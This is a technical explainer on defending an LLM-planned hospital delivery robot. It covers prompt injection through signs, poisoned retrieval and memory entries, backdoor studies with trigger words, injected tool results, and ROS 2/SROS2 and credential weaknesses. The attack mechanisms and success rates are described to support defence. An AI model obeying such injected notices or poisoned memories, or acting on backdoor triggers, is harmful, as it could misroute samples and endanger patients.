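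### Defences for a robot that must read signs

The delivery robot needs door plates to confirm it has reached the right ward. The hospital could mask text, label its source, or restrict what the text can influence.

| Defence | A genuine "Ward 6" plate | A notice redirecting the samples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking text | The planner can't read it | The planner can't read it | The robot loses useful signs |
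| Labelling the source | The planner reads it, marked as scene text | The planner may still follow it | The result depends on the model |
| Restricting influence | Software uses it to confirm the location | The gateway rejects the new destination | False signs can still cause delays |

Masking had the best results in Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment. Software found the writing in each picture and covered it with plain colour, and none of 5,400 attack trials succeeded. Those trials included many near-identical repeats, so they don't establish that masking never fails. Masking works only if the software finds all the writing. It didn't reduce normal performance, because putting a banana in a blue basket requires no reading, but Samarakoon and colleagues warn that it could impair a robot that has to read shelf markings or medicine labels.

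Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. The GPT-4o figure is an average, and the model still followed two of the notes every time when the command spelled out the sorting rule. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the original command reduced the rates to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. For the delivery robot, a second call would add delay, and the checking model would see the same hostile notice.

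Labelling the source is harder for the model, which has to use the text without obeying it. Steinberg and Gal compared three ways of presenting speech. When the operator's words and the attacker's arrived in the same audio stream, the models stopped in 6.7% to 12.2% of trials. Marking the operator as verified and the other speaker as unknown helped one model, which then stopped in 4.9% of trials instead of 11.8%. It made almost no difference to another, and the remaining two stopped slightly more often.

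When the operator's commands arrived as separate text, all four rates fell to between 2.2% and 3.9%. That result supports keeping commands and overheard speech apart, but the paper describes the set-up inconsistently. Its description of the method keeps the attacker's words in the audio transcript, while a later passage puts them in the operator's text message. If the later passage is right, the lower rates are little evidence about whether separating the two helps.

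A label is more useful when ordinary software acts on it. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot must be able to determine what a piece of scene text may modify, which skills it may invoke and whether it can change safety rules. The hospital could answer those questions in advance with a short list of permitted effects, in line with the separation Tsai and colleagues suggest. A sign could make the robot slow down, change route or ask staff for help, but it couldn't set a destination, open a drawer or raise a speed limit.

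The mission grant names laboratory reception, so the gateway rejects the trip to the store room even if the notice on the laboratory door fools the planner model. The robot then sends the ward a photograph of the notice. If the laboratory really has closed, a nurse can approve a new grant, and the delivery takes a few minutes longer.

A false door plate is harder to deal with, because the robot is allowed to use text to confirm its location. Suppose someone swaps the plates of Wards 6 and 7. The robot can guard against this by checking the plate against its map. If it reads "Ward 6" while its estimated position is 15 m from that ward's door on the map, and the estimate is normally accurate to within a metre, it should keep the drawer locked and call staff. To avoid showing the plate to the planner model, software can read it, compare it with the hospital's list of room names and pass on only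 the matching name, or "unknown" if nothing matches. Instructions written on a door would then reach the planner as "unknown", provided the software also masks the writing in any image the planner receives.

None of these experiments tested such restrictions on a working robot. Masking and warnings have measured success rates, while the case for restriction is based on how the system would work with a complete list and a reliable gateway. An accurate notice of a chemical spill, for example, might require a response that isn't on the list. The hospital could have its robots stop and ask staff in such cases, and review the requests each month to see which signs the list should cover.

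Restrictions on destinations also can't control what happens inside a VLA. If a VLA controls the arm within `pick_up`, writing on a rack could affect the grasp without changing the plan. Picking up a rack doesn't require reading, though, so the robot can confirm the barcode with a separate scanner and then give the VLA an image with the writing masked.

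## Retrieved documents, memory and tool results

A false ward rule can reach the whole fleet, even if the person who wrote it never enters the ward, whereas a false notice on a door misleads only the robots that pass it.

### How a ward rule reaches the prompt

Retrieval begins before anyone asks for a delivery. Indexing software splits the hospital's documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When the nurse makes her request, the same model converts it into a list q, and the software compares q with the list d for each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

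sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The software copies the highest-scoring passages, perhaps the top three, into the prompt. For a request to take blood samples from Ward 6 to the laboratory, a rule about sample deliveries might score 0.81, the east corridor rule 0.64 and the canteen menu 0.12. The score measures how closely the subjects match, not whether a passage is true or whether its writer had the authority to make a rule.

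Suppose the hospital lets a lighting contractor edit the ward-rules folder to record corridor closures. He adds a false rule that the west corridor is closed and that blood samples from Ward 6 go through the main entrance hall. The software indexes the change overnight. The next morning, it retrieves the rule for the nurse's request because the rule mentions her ward and blood samples, and the planner model plans a route through the hall. The gateway allows the trip because the mission grant is genuine, the hall is an approved route and the speed is 0.8 m/s.

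If the usual route is 120 m and the detour is 480 m, the trip takes 10 minutes instead of 2.5, and the rack passes through a public hall where someone could take it. With 100 such deliveries a day, the fleet loses 12.5 hours of driving time daily. A technician who inspects the robots will find no fault, and the logs will show them obeying a ward rule.

### Orders and false facts

The contractor's rule contains an order to use the hall and a claim that the corridor is closed. He could leave out the order, because a planner model that treats the claim as true will probably route the robot through the hall anyway. A filter for instructions might catch the original rule, but it would miss the claim on its own, just as it would miss forged sensor data.

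Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call this second kind of attack "policy conformant fact injection". They studied software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. Their attacker presents invented information as ordinary knowledge, and the agent saves it because it seems relevant. They found that existing defences against prompt injection don't adequately cover these attacks because they are designed to detect explicit malicious instructions.

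To catch a false fact, the hospital has to compare it with independent information, such as the facilities department's list of closures. Comparing it with other stored passages may not help. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one defence, A-MemGuard, which looks for memories that disagree with a consensus, doesn't work for memories of plain facts because they contain no reasoning to compare.

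### Poisoned examples and trigger words

Two robot studies from 2024 tested poisoned text in the prompt, though neither tested a simple false rule like the contractor's. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned some of the worked examples (half of them by default) that show a model how to turn instructions into robot programs. When a user's instruction contained a trigger word such as "slowly", GPT-3.5 wrote a program that called a harmless-sounding function the attacker had already planted in the robot's software. The function misbehaved only when the camera saw a trigger object, such as a blue phone.

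*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents BALD, a set of attacks that includes one on retrieval. The victim must first adopt a model that the attacker has fine-tuned to contain a hidden behaviour and then published. The attacker also adds a factually correct passage to the victim's knowledge database. The passage describes a particular situation and contains trigger words. When the robot encounters that situation, the software retrieves the passage, and the trigger words set off the hidden behaviour.

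| Study | Test | Attacker's aim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Simulated household robot | Throw away a phone | 82.5% |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | Handle the wrong object | 83.3% |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Small Jetbot vehicle | Disrupt lane keeping, obstacle avoidance or parking | 90–100% |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Autonomous test vehicle | Hit a cardboard box | 8 of 10 runs |
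| Jiao and colleagues | HighwayEnv driving simulator | Change lanes incorrectly | 95.2–100% |
| Jiao and colleagues | nuScenes driving data | Drive into an obstacle | 35.5% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Simulated household robot | Put a knife on a bed | 100% |

The Jetbot figures come from 20 runs of each task. The vehicle also failed in 20% to 25% of runs without the trigger object, so the attack may not have caused all of the failures. The larger test vehicle never hit the box without the trigger. In the two runs where the attack failed, its camera hadn't recognised the trigger.

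On nuScenes, BALD's attack succeeded 35.5% of the time against each of the three models. It failed only when the software did not retrieve the poisoned passage. That passage described a grey bin, while the one in HighwayEnv described a red Mazda with its hazard lights on. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a specific description makes retrieval more likely. A very specific situation may be rare in driving, but a hospital robot could repeat the same trip from Ward 6 to the laboratory many times a day. An attacker could then write a passage about that trip that is both easy to retrieve and often relevant.

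Adding honest examples to the prompt helped only sometimes. With two, the poisoned PaLM2 model behaved mostly normally, but the poisoned GPT-3.5 still followed the attacker almost every time even with ten. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried up to eight honest examples on an image-reasoning task, which reduced the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 80.6%. They also asked five Python developers to inspect 20 poisoned programs, and none found anything suspicious. When the developers could also read the planted function, they detected 65%, taking 15.4 minutes on average. A person who approves the delivery robot's plans would face the same difficulty, because a plan shows a call to `drive_to` but not the code behind it.

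The contractor couldn't carry out either attack with document access alone, because he would also need to plant a function on the robot or persuade the hospital to install a tampered model. Jiao and colleagues tested an older attack, BadChain, which poisons only the examples in the prompt. It succeeded in 5.6% to 48.4% of cases against driving models that had been fine-tuned without tampering. Those models date from the GPT-3.5 era. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes 58 attack records, only two of which involve context, memory or retrieval. The contractor's false closure is plausible because of how retrieval works, but these experiments don't show how often a current planner would act on it.

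### How one exposure becomes a lasting fault

A robot with long-term memory writes some of the documents it later retrieves. If the delivery robot reads a false closure notice on a door and saves a note about it, the note can still influence deliveries the following week, even if someone removes the notice an hour later. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that poisoning a robot's memory can cause repeated unsafe physical behaviour. It also cites AgentPoison, an attack through agents' memory whose tests included driving and healthcare agents.

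Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which an agent writes to memory. It may save something because a passage it reads contains an instruction to do so, or because its standing instructions are to save anything useful. It may summarise a long history to save space, which can make repeated claims look important. Or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The last is especially risky for a robot, because a procedure directly controls later actions. If the detour through the entrance hall gets the samples to the laboratory, the software could record it as a successful route.

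Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46% in tests on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. They count an attack as successful when the false entry or a paraphrase of it reaches the memory store, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents later did harm. They also cite incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock that researchers reported in 2025.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted one poisoned tool result into a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, then watched what the agent did in later sessions. The benchmark has 155 such series and tests five memory systems. All five were susceptible, and refining the attack for a particular system increased its success by about 2% to 31%.

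They distinguish *persistence*, in which the original entry survives and the agent retrieves it again, from *propagation*, in which the agent writes the false information into new entries. On the delivery robot, the original entry might be a false note that the west corridor is closed. After each detour, the robot might add a note that it went through the hall because of the closure. A technician who deletes the first note would leave the others.

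Yang and colleagues also measure the damage in two ways. The first is the share of series in which the attacker achieves their aim at least once after the insertion, and the second is the share of all later tasks in which they achieve it. If the attack makes one of a robot's next 25 deliveries go wrong, the series counts as a success for the attacker by the first measure, but only 4% of its tasks do by the second. The hospital needs the first measure to assess the risk of a wrong medicine and the second to assess delays.

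An attack through memory has to pass three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls writing, retrieval and utilisation. Repeated use raises the chance that it eventually succeeds. As an invented example, suppose a false note has a 50% chance of entering a delivery robot's memory. If the note is stored, the robot has a 40% chance of retrieving it on each later delivery and, if it does, a 50% chance of acting on it. The chance that a given delivery goes wrong is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Over ten deliveries, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%, if retrieval and use are independent from one delivery to the next.

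Rates from software agents may be too high for robots, because a gateway may block an action that an email program would carry out, and a robot may see that a corridor is open. The rates may also be too low. If a false note says a corridor is closed, robots will avoid it and won't see that it is open. Hospital deliveries are also repetitive, so a false note has more chances to be retrieved. Dash and colleagues exclude memory shared by several users, whereas the hospital might give all 40 robots a common memory so that each could learn from the others' trips.

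### A tool call the hospital can't see

The planner model may also use documents that never pass through the hospital's systems. In the third attack that Nagaraja and colleagues trace, the attacker has compromised an outside service, such as a knowledge base. The hospital's software sends a normal prompt to the cloud model, which queries the knowledge base through the provider's own tools while preparing the plan. The reply includes an entry about a fake new site policy that suspends obstacle avoidance in the area. The model uses the entry in its plan, and the hospital's software turns the plan into commands for the robot.

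The hospital has no record of this exchange, so it can't check the reply beforehand, and after an accident it may be unable to tell whether the fault came from the nurse's request, the model or the knowledge base. An attacker who has influenced the model through any route could also make it send details from the prompt, such as a patient's name, to a service the attacker controls.

On the delivery robot, the false entry couldn't turn off the safety controller, which doesn't take settings from the planner model, but it could still send the robot through a crowded hall. The hospital could prevent this chain of events by disabling the provider's tools and having its own server look up the information. A compromised service could still give a false answer, but the server could log it, label its source and reject anything that claims to change a safety rule. If the hospital needs the provider's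 tools, it could ask the provider to return a record of every tool call along with the plan, although it would have to trust that the record was complete.

### Access rules for the document store

Dash and colleagues found that once agents decide to save an entry, they typically do so without checking it, and that they have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. The hospital could address both problems with ordinary software. The table shows how five measures would affect the contractor's false closure.

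| Measure | Effect on the false closure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | The contractor can propose it, but a facilities manager must publish it | The manager may approve it without checking |
| Source labels | Software can see that a contractor wrote it | A summary may lose the label |
| Expiry dates | It stops affecting robots at the end of the day | It causes delays until then |
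| Separate stores | It remains a temporary note and can't replace a ward rule | The planner may still act on the note |
| Safety limits outside retrieval | It can't raise a speed limit or unlock a drawer | A detour can stay within every limit |

Restricting write permissions is the most direct remedy, since the attack began with an account that had more access than it needed. The contractor needs to report closures, but not to write rules about where blood samples go. The robots should not be able to change ward rules either, or one of them could read a misleading door sign and record it as hospital policy. Requiring approval for every note would be slow and cause approval fatigue, so the hospital could let robots save minor notes freely and require approval only for entries that affect the whole fleet.

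Liu and colleagues argue that information should reach the planner labelled with its source, authority, integrity and freshness, and with the actions it may influence. They base this on the structure of these systems and don't measure how well the labels work. As with scene text, ordinary software should enforce the labels, for example by never returning a contractor's note when the planner asks about medicines. When the robot summarises several passages, the summary should carry the label of the least trusted one. Otherwise a contractor's claim could gain a manager's authority by appearing in the same paragraph as a manager's claim.

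Copies and summaries of stored notes should keep the earliest expiry time of their sources. Otherwise, if a contractor's false note about a corridor closure expires at 18:00 but the robot writes a new note about the closure at 17:55, the false claim could last another day. Short lifetimes suit notes about spills and closures but not permanent rules about radiation or infection, because losing such a rule could be more dangerous than keeping an outdated corridor notice.

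Nagaraja and colleagues draw session memory, skills, and prompts and policies as three separate stores. They warn that an attacker's text in the memory or policy store can affect the robot each time the software retrieves it. With separate stores, the hospital can set different write permissions for each one and clear the robots' notes after an incident without losing the ward rules. The separation protects the planner only if the software also keeps the stores' roles distinct when it builds the prompt.

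The gateway should read its speed limits, forbidden areas and drawer permissions from its own settings and never from retrieved text. Like a sign, a retrieved passage could then add a restriction but not remove one. This is the strongest protection against a passage that claims to suspend a safety rule, but it doesn't stop the false closure, which only adds a restriction. To catch that, the hospital could have the task server flag any detour that more than doubles the usual travel time. The trip through the entrance hall takes four times as long, so the server would check with the facilities department whether the west corridor is really closed.

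If the closure is false, staff have to remove more than the contractor's rule. Each note and summary should list the passages it came from, so that the software can find and delete every entry that repeats the closure, including those the robots wrote.

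## The ROS 2 graph and credentials

A program that can publish on `/cmd_vel` can turn the delivery robot's wheels directly, without misleading the planner model or obtaining a mission grant. Whether an outsider's program can do this depends on how the builders configured the ROS 2 graph and who holds its keys.

### What an unprotected graph allows

If a visitor connects a laptop to the network that carries the robot's ROS 2 messages, DDS has no central server that could reject it. Programs find one another by exchanging discovery messages, and the replies can reveal which nodes are running. A forum post, *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, describes a test message that revealed nodes using one DDS product, Cyclone DDS, but got no reply from another, Fast DDS. Other messages can still reveal Fast DDS nodes, so the lack of a reply doesn't mean that Fast DDS is more secure.

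Even topic names are useful to an attacker. A topic called `/drawer_status` suggests that the robot has a drawer worth opening. The laptop can also read the messages, because ROS 2 sends them unencrypted by default, as Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. On the delivery robot, the messages might include camera images of patients.

The attacker's laptop can also publish messages. If the robot's own software sends 20 velocity messages a second and the laptop sends 200, about 91% of the messages reaching the motion controller (200 of 220) come from the laptop, so the wheels would follow the attacker's commands nearly all the time. False laser scans or positions can crowd out genuine ones in the same way. According to Deng and colleagues, the attack is hard to detect or trace because the messages don't identify their publisher.

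Moulard and colleagues rate each threat to robots from 1 to 3 on five criteria and add the scores. They give unauthorised writing to a communication channel the maximum of 15, and unauthorised listening 14. The scores are judgements about how serious and how easy the attacks are, and don't measure how often they happen.

### How SROS2 controls access

SROS2 lets engineers give each program an identity and a list of permitted topics. They first create a *certificate authority*, a key pair whose private key signs certificates. Each program uses the authority's public certificate to check them. According to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, the tools create a single authority for both identities and permissions, with a certificate that lasts ten years. DDS also allows a separate authority for each, in which case someone who stole the identity authority's private key could create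 a new identity but couldn't give it access to any topic.

The *keystore* is the folder that holds the keys, certificates and policies. Anyone who can read the authority's private key can add programs and change their permissions. If the hospital loses the key, it can no longer do either, so it needs a secure backup. The robot doesn't need this key to run, so the hospital can keep it on an offline computer.

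Engineers often set up a test by creating the whole keystore in one folder on one machine. If they then copy that folder to the robot, they also copy the certificate authority's private key. In an example in ROS 2's *Deployment Guidelines*, each device has its own part of the keystore.

An *enclave* is an identity and a set of permissions that one or more processes use. Each enclave needs six files. Its private key, certificate and signed permissions are unique to it. The governance file and the certificates of the identity and permissions authorities are the same throughout the system.

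The *governance file* sets rules for the whole system, such as how to treat programs that can't authenticate themselves and whether to encrypt discovery messages. The *permissions file* lists the topics an enclave may publish to and those it may read. The authority signs both files. If someone changes a signed permissions file, even by adding a blank line, the signature check fails and, with security enforced, nodes that use that file won't start, though nodes with valid files still will.

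When two programs connect, each checks that the other's certificate comes from an authority it trusts. DDS then applies the permissions and encrypts the messages with AES-GCM, which also detects alterations. The laptop has no valid certificate, so a correctly configured system won't accept its velocity messages.

All of this depends on a few environment variables. One turns security on, and another determines whether ROS 2 enforces it. In permissive mode, a program without security files can start unprotected, so a missing file can leave part of the robot open without any visible fault. The hospital should therefore use strict enforcement and make sure the governance file excludes unauthenticated programs.

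SROS2 also leaves out DDS's security logging. After an incident, the hospital may know which programs had permission to publish but not which of them did, unless it keeps its own records.

### A permission table for the delivery robot

The navigation node normally publishes on `/cmd_vel`. To make the controller gateway the only publisher on `/cmd_vel`, the engineers can have the navigation node send its velocities to `/cmd_vel_proposed` instead. The gateway checks each one and publishes the approved velocity on `/cmd_vel`. Remote-control commands also go through the gateway.

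| Enclave | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | `/camera` | Nothing |
| Laser scanner | `/scan` | Nothing |
| Language software | `/skill_request` | `/camera`, `/task_status` |
| Remote control | `/remote_proposed` | `/camera`, `/odom` |
| Navigation | `/cmd_vel_proposed` | `/scan`, `/odom`, `/approved_goal` |
| Controller gateway | `/cmd_vel`, `/approved_goal`, `/task_status` | `/skill_request`, `/cmd_vel_proposed`, `/remote_proposed`, `/scan`, `/odom` |
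| Motion controller | `/odom` | `/cmd_vel` |
| Diagnostics | `/diagnostics` | `/odom`, `/task_status` |

In the table, `/odom` carries the robot's movement as measured by its wheels. The safety controller isn't listed because it can cut power to the motors without a ROS 2 message. The table is simplified. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that ROS 2 builds actions from topics and services, so an action such as `drive_to` needs several permissions. The tools can translate permissions from ROS 2 terms into the form DDS uses, according to *SROS2* (2022), the paper that introduced them.

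ROS 2 policies allow access only where a rule grants it, so the navigation enclave needs no explicit ban on `/cmd_vel`. But a careless rule for another program can still expose the topic. Suppose an engineer wants the diagnostics program to publish test results on several topics and gives it permission to publish on `*`, which matches every topic. An attacker who takes over that program can then publish on `/cmd_vel`. The motion controller will accept the messages because they come from an authenticated program with permission to send them. A narrower rule such as `/cmd_*` would also allow this.

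The engineers can check for this automatically. For a topic t, let

P(t) = {e : a publishing rule of enclave e matches t}.

The table requires P(`/cmd_vel`) = {controller gateway}. The wildcard adds diagnostics to this set, so the software that prepares a release should not sign the files. The check must also cover services, because a program that can change the gateway's settings through a service may not need to publish velocities to affect the robot's motion.

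New enclaves need the same attention. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls*, the engineer has to edit a permissions file and sign it again to limit a node to one topic. *SROS2* describes tools that instead work out permissions from a running system. This saves work, but it would copy any unnecessary access the system already had. It could also leave out permissions that are rarely needed. If nobody used remote control while the tools were recording the system's activity, the technician might find it blocked the first time a robot got stuck.

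Engineers sometimes run several nodes in one process, which can also bypass the restrictions in the table because ROS 2 gives all the nodes in a process a single enclave with their combined permissions. If the navigation node and the gateway shared a process, the navigation node would gain permission to publish on `/cmd_vel`, so the gateway should run in its own process.

Even a perfect table does not control the content of messages. The attack by Shen and colleagues showed that SROS2 gives a false message sent by an authorised program the same protection as a true one.

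### Flaws in Secure ROS 2

Deng and colleagues examined what SROS2 can do when an attacker controls one robot in a group. The attacker has full control of that robot and its keys but can't forge certificates or break encryption. A malicious package could give someone this kind of control.

They began with the parts of ROS 2 that handle communication, in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines, and reduced them to 23 key functions. They then described how these functions interact in a formal language and used a model checker to search for sequences of events that break six requirements, drawn from Moulard and colleagues' threat model. One requirement is that, for every program i and topic j,

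actual permission(i, j) = permission set by the owner(i, j)

at all times. The search found four flaws, which were present in all three ROS 2 releases they examined.

| Flaw | What the hostile robot can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old permissions files still have valid signatures | Keep a copy of an old file and use it to regain access | Revoke outdated certificates and permissions |
| Permissions change only when a program restarts | Refuse to restart and keep its old access | Make all programs leave and rejoin after a change |
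| The default settings sign some message information without encrypting it | See which programs use which topics | Change the setting to encrypt it |
| Sample permissions files contain details of other programs | Read those details in its own file | Give each program a file with only its own permissions |

Deng and colleagues tested the first three flaws in simulation. In an airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to doors in areas where it no longer worked and closed them on other robots. On a campus, a robot sent false positions in another robot's name, and the control station planned a route that led the impersonated robot into obstacles. In a clinic, a robot recorded the others' locations every minute, which showed that one of them was delivering items and another was patrolling between nurses' rooms.

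They repeated the attacks with three TurtleBot 3 robots in a warehouse set-up. When the victim's obstacle avoidance was off, the false positions made it crash into walls and other robots. When it was on, the victim stopped working because its commands conflicted with what its sensors detected. Obstacle avoidance therefore replaced collisions with a loss of service, which is a large improvement unless the robot's task is urgent, such as delivering a blood sample.

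A visitor with only a laptop can't exploit three of the flaws, because they require a robot's credentials or its permissions file. The other flaw leaves some message information unencrypted, so anyone who can capture the network traffic can read it. The method can't prove that there are no other flaws. Deng and colleagues noticed that the size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal which programs are communicating, which the method couldn't detect.

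ROS 2's developers acknowledged the findings and added instructions for revoking certificates. As Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* explains, since the Humble release of May 2022 an enclave can include a certificate revocation list, which programs use to reject certificates before they expire. The fix is only partial because someone has to add the certificate to the list, get the list to every robot and make sure that running programs load it. Deng and colleagues wrote that a complete, automatic solution didn't yet exist, and that unreliable networks would make it impossible to eliminate the first two flaws entirely.

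The hospital can avoid much of this problem by changing permissions only with a software release, restarting every node afterwards and giving permissions files short lifetimes. It should also check how its version encrypts message information instead of assuming that a newer release has fixed the default.

Deng and colleagues proposed a stronger defence that encrypts each message for specific recipients and lets them verify the sender. It stopped all three attacks when the researchers repeated the physical tests. It doesn't prevent a hostile robot from flooding the network, and a hospital that adopted it would have to maintain another security component.

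Published vulnerability lists give a less reliable picture of SROS2. Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450* describes a flaw in ROS 2's permissions that supposedly lets attackers run code and gain privileges, but several third parties dispute that there is reasonable evidence for it. Tenable's *CVE-2023-51198*, about an older release, carries the same warning. A scanner that counts both entries would report more flaws than anyone has shown to exist. Searching only for "ROS 2" would miss flaws listed under the name of the DDS product. The hospital should record the exact product and version on its robots and check the developer's security notices for both.

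### Flaws in robots on sale

SROS2 can't help if the manufacturer leaves DDS open, as Unitree did on its Go2 robot dog. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-27509, in several firmware versions. One DDS topic accepted messages without checking the sender's identity or permissions. An attacker on the same network could use it to store a program on the robot and link it to a button on the handheld controller. When the operator pressed the button, the program ran with full administrator rights, and the link survived a restart.

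The attacker didn't need a password or any contact with a language model. The operator who set off the attack may have been doing an ordinary task, so an investigator relying on a log of button presses would blame an innocent person. DDS authentication would have kept an outsider from sending the message. But a topic that lets senders run programs as administrator is dangerous even if every sender is authenticated, and the delivery robot shouldn't have one.

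GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as 8.0 or 8.5 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. Its record includes CISA's assessment that a working demonstration exists and that a successful attack gives total control. As of 1 October 2026, the record put the chance of exploitation at 0.44%. That figure is a general forecast and would be a poor guide to the risk at a hospital whose visitors could reach the robot's network. The record lists no fixed version and no notice from the manufacturer. Unitree may still have fixed the flaw, so an owner would need to ask the company or test the robot.

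The flaw that INCIBE listed in the G1 humanoid also came from missing authentication. A hospital could protect every program it installed on such a robot and still leave the manufacturer's own software exposed.

The 2025 UniPwn attack on Unitree robots worked over Bluetooth and could spread from one robot to another. A secure network isn't enough to stop such an attack, because Bluetooth bypasses the hospital's Wi-Fi and firewall. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate cryptographic keys for each robot, with Unitree's robots, which have had credential flaws that affected whole fleets. If all 40 delivery robots shared one secret, an attacker who extracted it from one could use it against the other 39. If each robot had its own secret, the extracted one wouldn't work on the others.

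Shared secrets also make repairs slower, because the hospital can't replace the secret on one robot without replacing it on all of them. Some flaws are even harder to repair, such as the one in the G1's radio, which Unitree said it could fix only with new hardware. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask which keys the robots share and whether the manufacturer can change them remotely.

### Why teams leave SROS2 off

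With eight enclaves on each of 40 robots, the hospital has 320 identities. Each has three files of its own, or 960 in total, not counting shared files. The tools can generate the files, but someone still has to decide what each program may do, and distribute and renew the files. When an engineer adds or renames a topic, at least two permissions files usually need new signatures.

A missing permission can stop a robot in the middle of a working day. SROS2 also makes some faults harder to find, because it hides the map of nodes and topics that engineers use for debugging. An engineer under pressure may turn SROS2 off to find a fault and forget to turn it back on. The robot runs normally without it, so the mistake is easy to miss. The hospital can check for this with a daily test in which a program without a certificate tries to join the graph. If the program succeeds, the robot stays in its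 charging bay.

The other common objection to DDS security is performance. Kim's tests showed that it reduces efficiency, and *Distributed Robotic Systems in the Edge-Cloud Continuum with ROS 2* (2022), a review, suggests using such measurements to choose security settings. The loss depends so much on the computer, network and messages that measurements from another robot would be a poor guide.

The messages that matter most for safety are small. A velocity message on `/cmd_vel` contains six 8-byte numbers, so 20 messages a second amount to 960 bytes. An uncompressed colour camera image of 640 × 480 pixels takes 921,600 bytes, and 30 images a second come to about 27.6 MB, which is 28,800 times as much data to encrypt. Encryption also takes a fixed amount of work per message, whatever its size, but if it overloads the robot's computer, the engineers should compress the images or send fewer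 before they consider leaving `/cmd_vel` unprotected.

### Network isolation and Zenoh

Some teams rely on a separate network instead of SROS2. The delivery robot, for example, could keep all DDS traffic on an internal cable and let only a small program exchange tasks and status with the hospital's servers. Moulard and colleagues recommend separating internet-facing channels from those that only the robot uses. Isolation would keep the visitor's laptop off the graph with almost no loss of speed. It would also block the attacks that Deng and colleagues carried out between robots, since the robots would no longer share a graph.

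Network isolation doesn't restrict a program that is already inside the network. If an attacker takes over the diagnostics program on an isolated robot without SROS2, that program can publish on `/cmd_vel`. Isolation also fails when someone plugs a device into a maintenance port or when the robot has a forgotten radio. Changing the DDS domain number, which separates groups of programs on a shared network, protects even less because any program can choose the same number.

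The hospital has good reason to use both, because isolation reduces the number of people who can reach the graph and SROS2 limits what each program can do there. If SROS2 isn't ready when the first robots arrive, isolation is the better temporary measure, provided that the threat model records that every program inside the robot can move it.

According to Lee and colleagues, ROS 2 systems that use Zenoh commonly have a router that helps programs find one another and forwards data between them. The router is a convenient place for the hospital to filter traffic, but an attacker who controls it can interrupt everything that passes through, and perhaps read or alter whatever the programs haven't encrypted themselves.

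Zenoh has its own security settings. According to ROS 2's *Setting up security*, a tool can generate them from SROS2 policies and keystores, including rules for access, authentication and encryption. The permission table would therefore carry over, including any wildcard in it. Deng and colleagues argue that replacing DDS wouldn't remove the flaws they found, because the flaws come from the design of SROS2, not the protocol underneath. They didn't test Zenoh, which loads its settings differently, so the hospital should repeat the tests with an old permission and a program that keeps running when told to restart.

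### The credential inventory

The graph's keys are only some of the secrets that someone could use to move a delivery robot. The hospital needs a list of all of them, with a named person responsible for each.

| Credential | What it permits | Where to keep it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node keys | Joining the graph with one enclave's permissions | On one robot, readable only by that enclave's process | Add the certificate to the revocation list, issue a new identity and restart the nodes |
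| Certificate-authority key | Creating identities and changing permissions | Offline, with a secure backup | Replace the authority's certificate on every robot that trusts it and reissue all identities |
| Cloud-model key | Sending prompts on the hospital's account | On the hospital's server, not on the robots | Cancel it with the provider and install a new one |
| Operator tokens | Requesting tasks as a member of staff | On the staff member's device, for a short time | End the session and cancel any unfinished grants |
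| Grant-signing key | Creating mission grants for any robot | In protected hardware at the task server | Install a new public key on all 40 robots and reject grants signed with the old key |
| Maintenance logins | Changing software and settings on a robot | With individual technicians, preferably on hardware keys | Disable the technician's account and end open sessions |
| Update-signing key | Approving software for the whole fleet | Offline or in protected hardware at the supplier | Make every robot stop trusting it and accept a replacement |

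ROS 2 allows one certificate authority for the whole fleet or a separate one for each robot. A shared authority means fewer keys to protect, but it could let one robot drive another if they can reach each other's graphs. For example, robot 17 would trust the certificate of robot 18's gateway, which the permission table allows to publish on `/cmd_vel`. The engineers can prevent this by including the robot's number in topic names, such as `/robot17/cmd_vel`, and in the permissions. Separate authorities would also prevent it, and a stolen authority key would then expose only one robot.

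Suppose a thief takes robot 17 from a loading bay. Moulard and colleagues recommend encrypting a robot's storage and keeping the key in a secure chip, which makes the files harder to read when the robot is switched off. If the robot was running when the thief took it, the hospital should assume that every secret on it has leaked. If each robot has its own node keys, staff revoke robot 17's eight certificates, disable its access to the task server and replace any network password it held. If the robots share node keys, staff must also replace the keys on the other 39, and deliveries might stop while they do so.

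Putting the same cloud-model key on every robot makes them easy to set up, but a thief who copied it from one robot could run up charges or exhaust the hospital's quota, leaving the other robots without a planner. Depending on the provider, the key might also give access to stored prompts that contain patients' names. If the robots send their requests through the hospital's server, only the server needs the key, and the server can block robot 17 without interrupting the rest.

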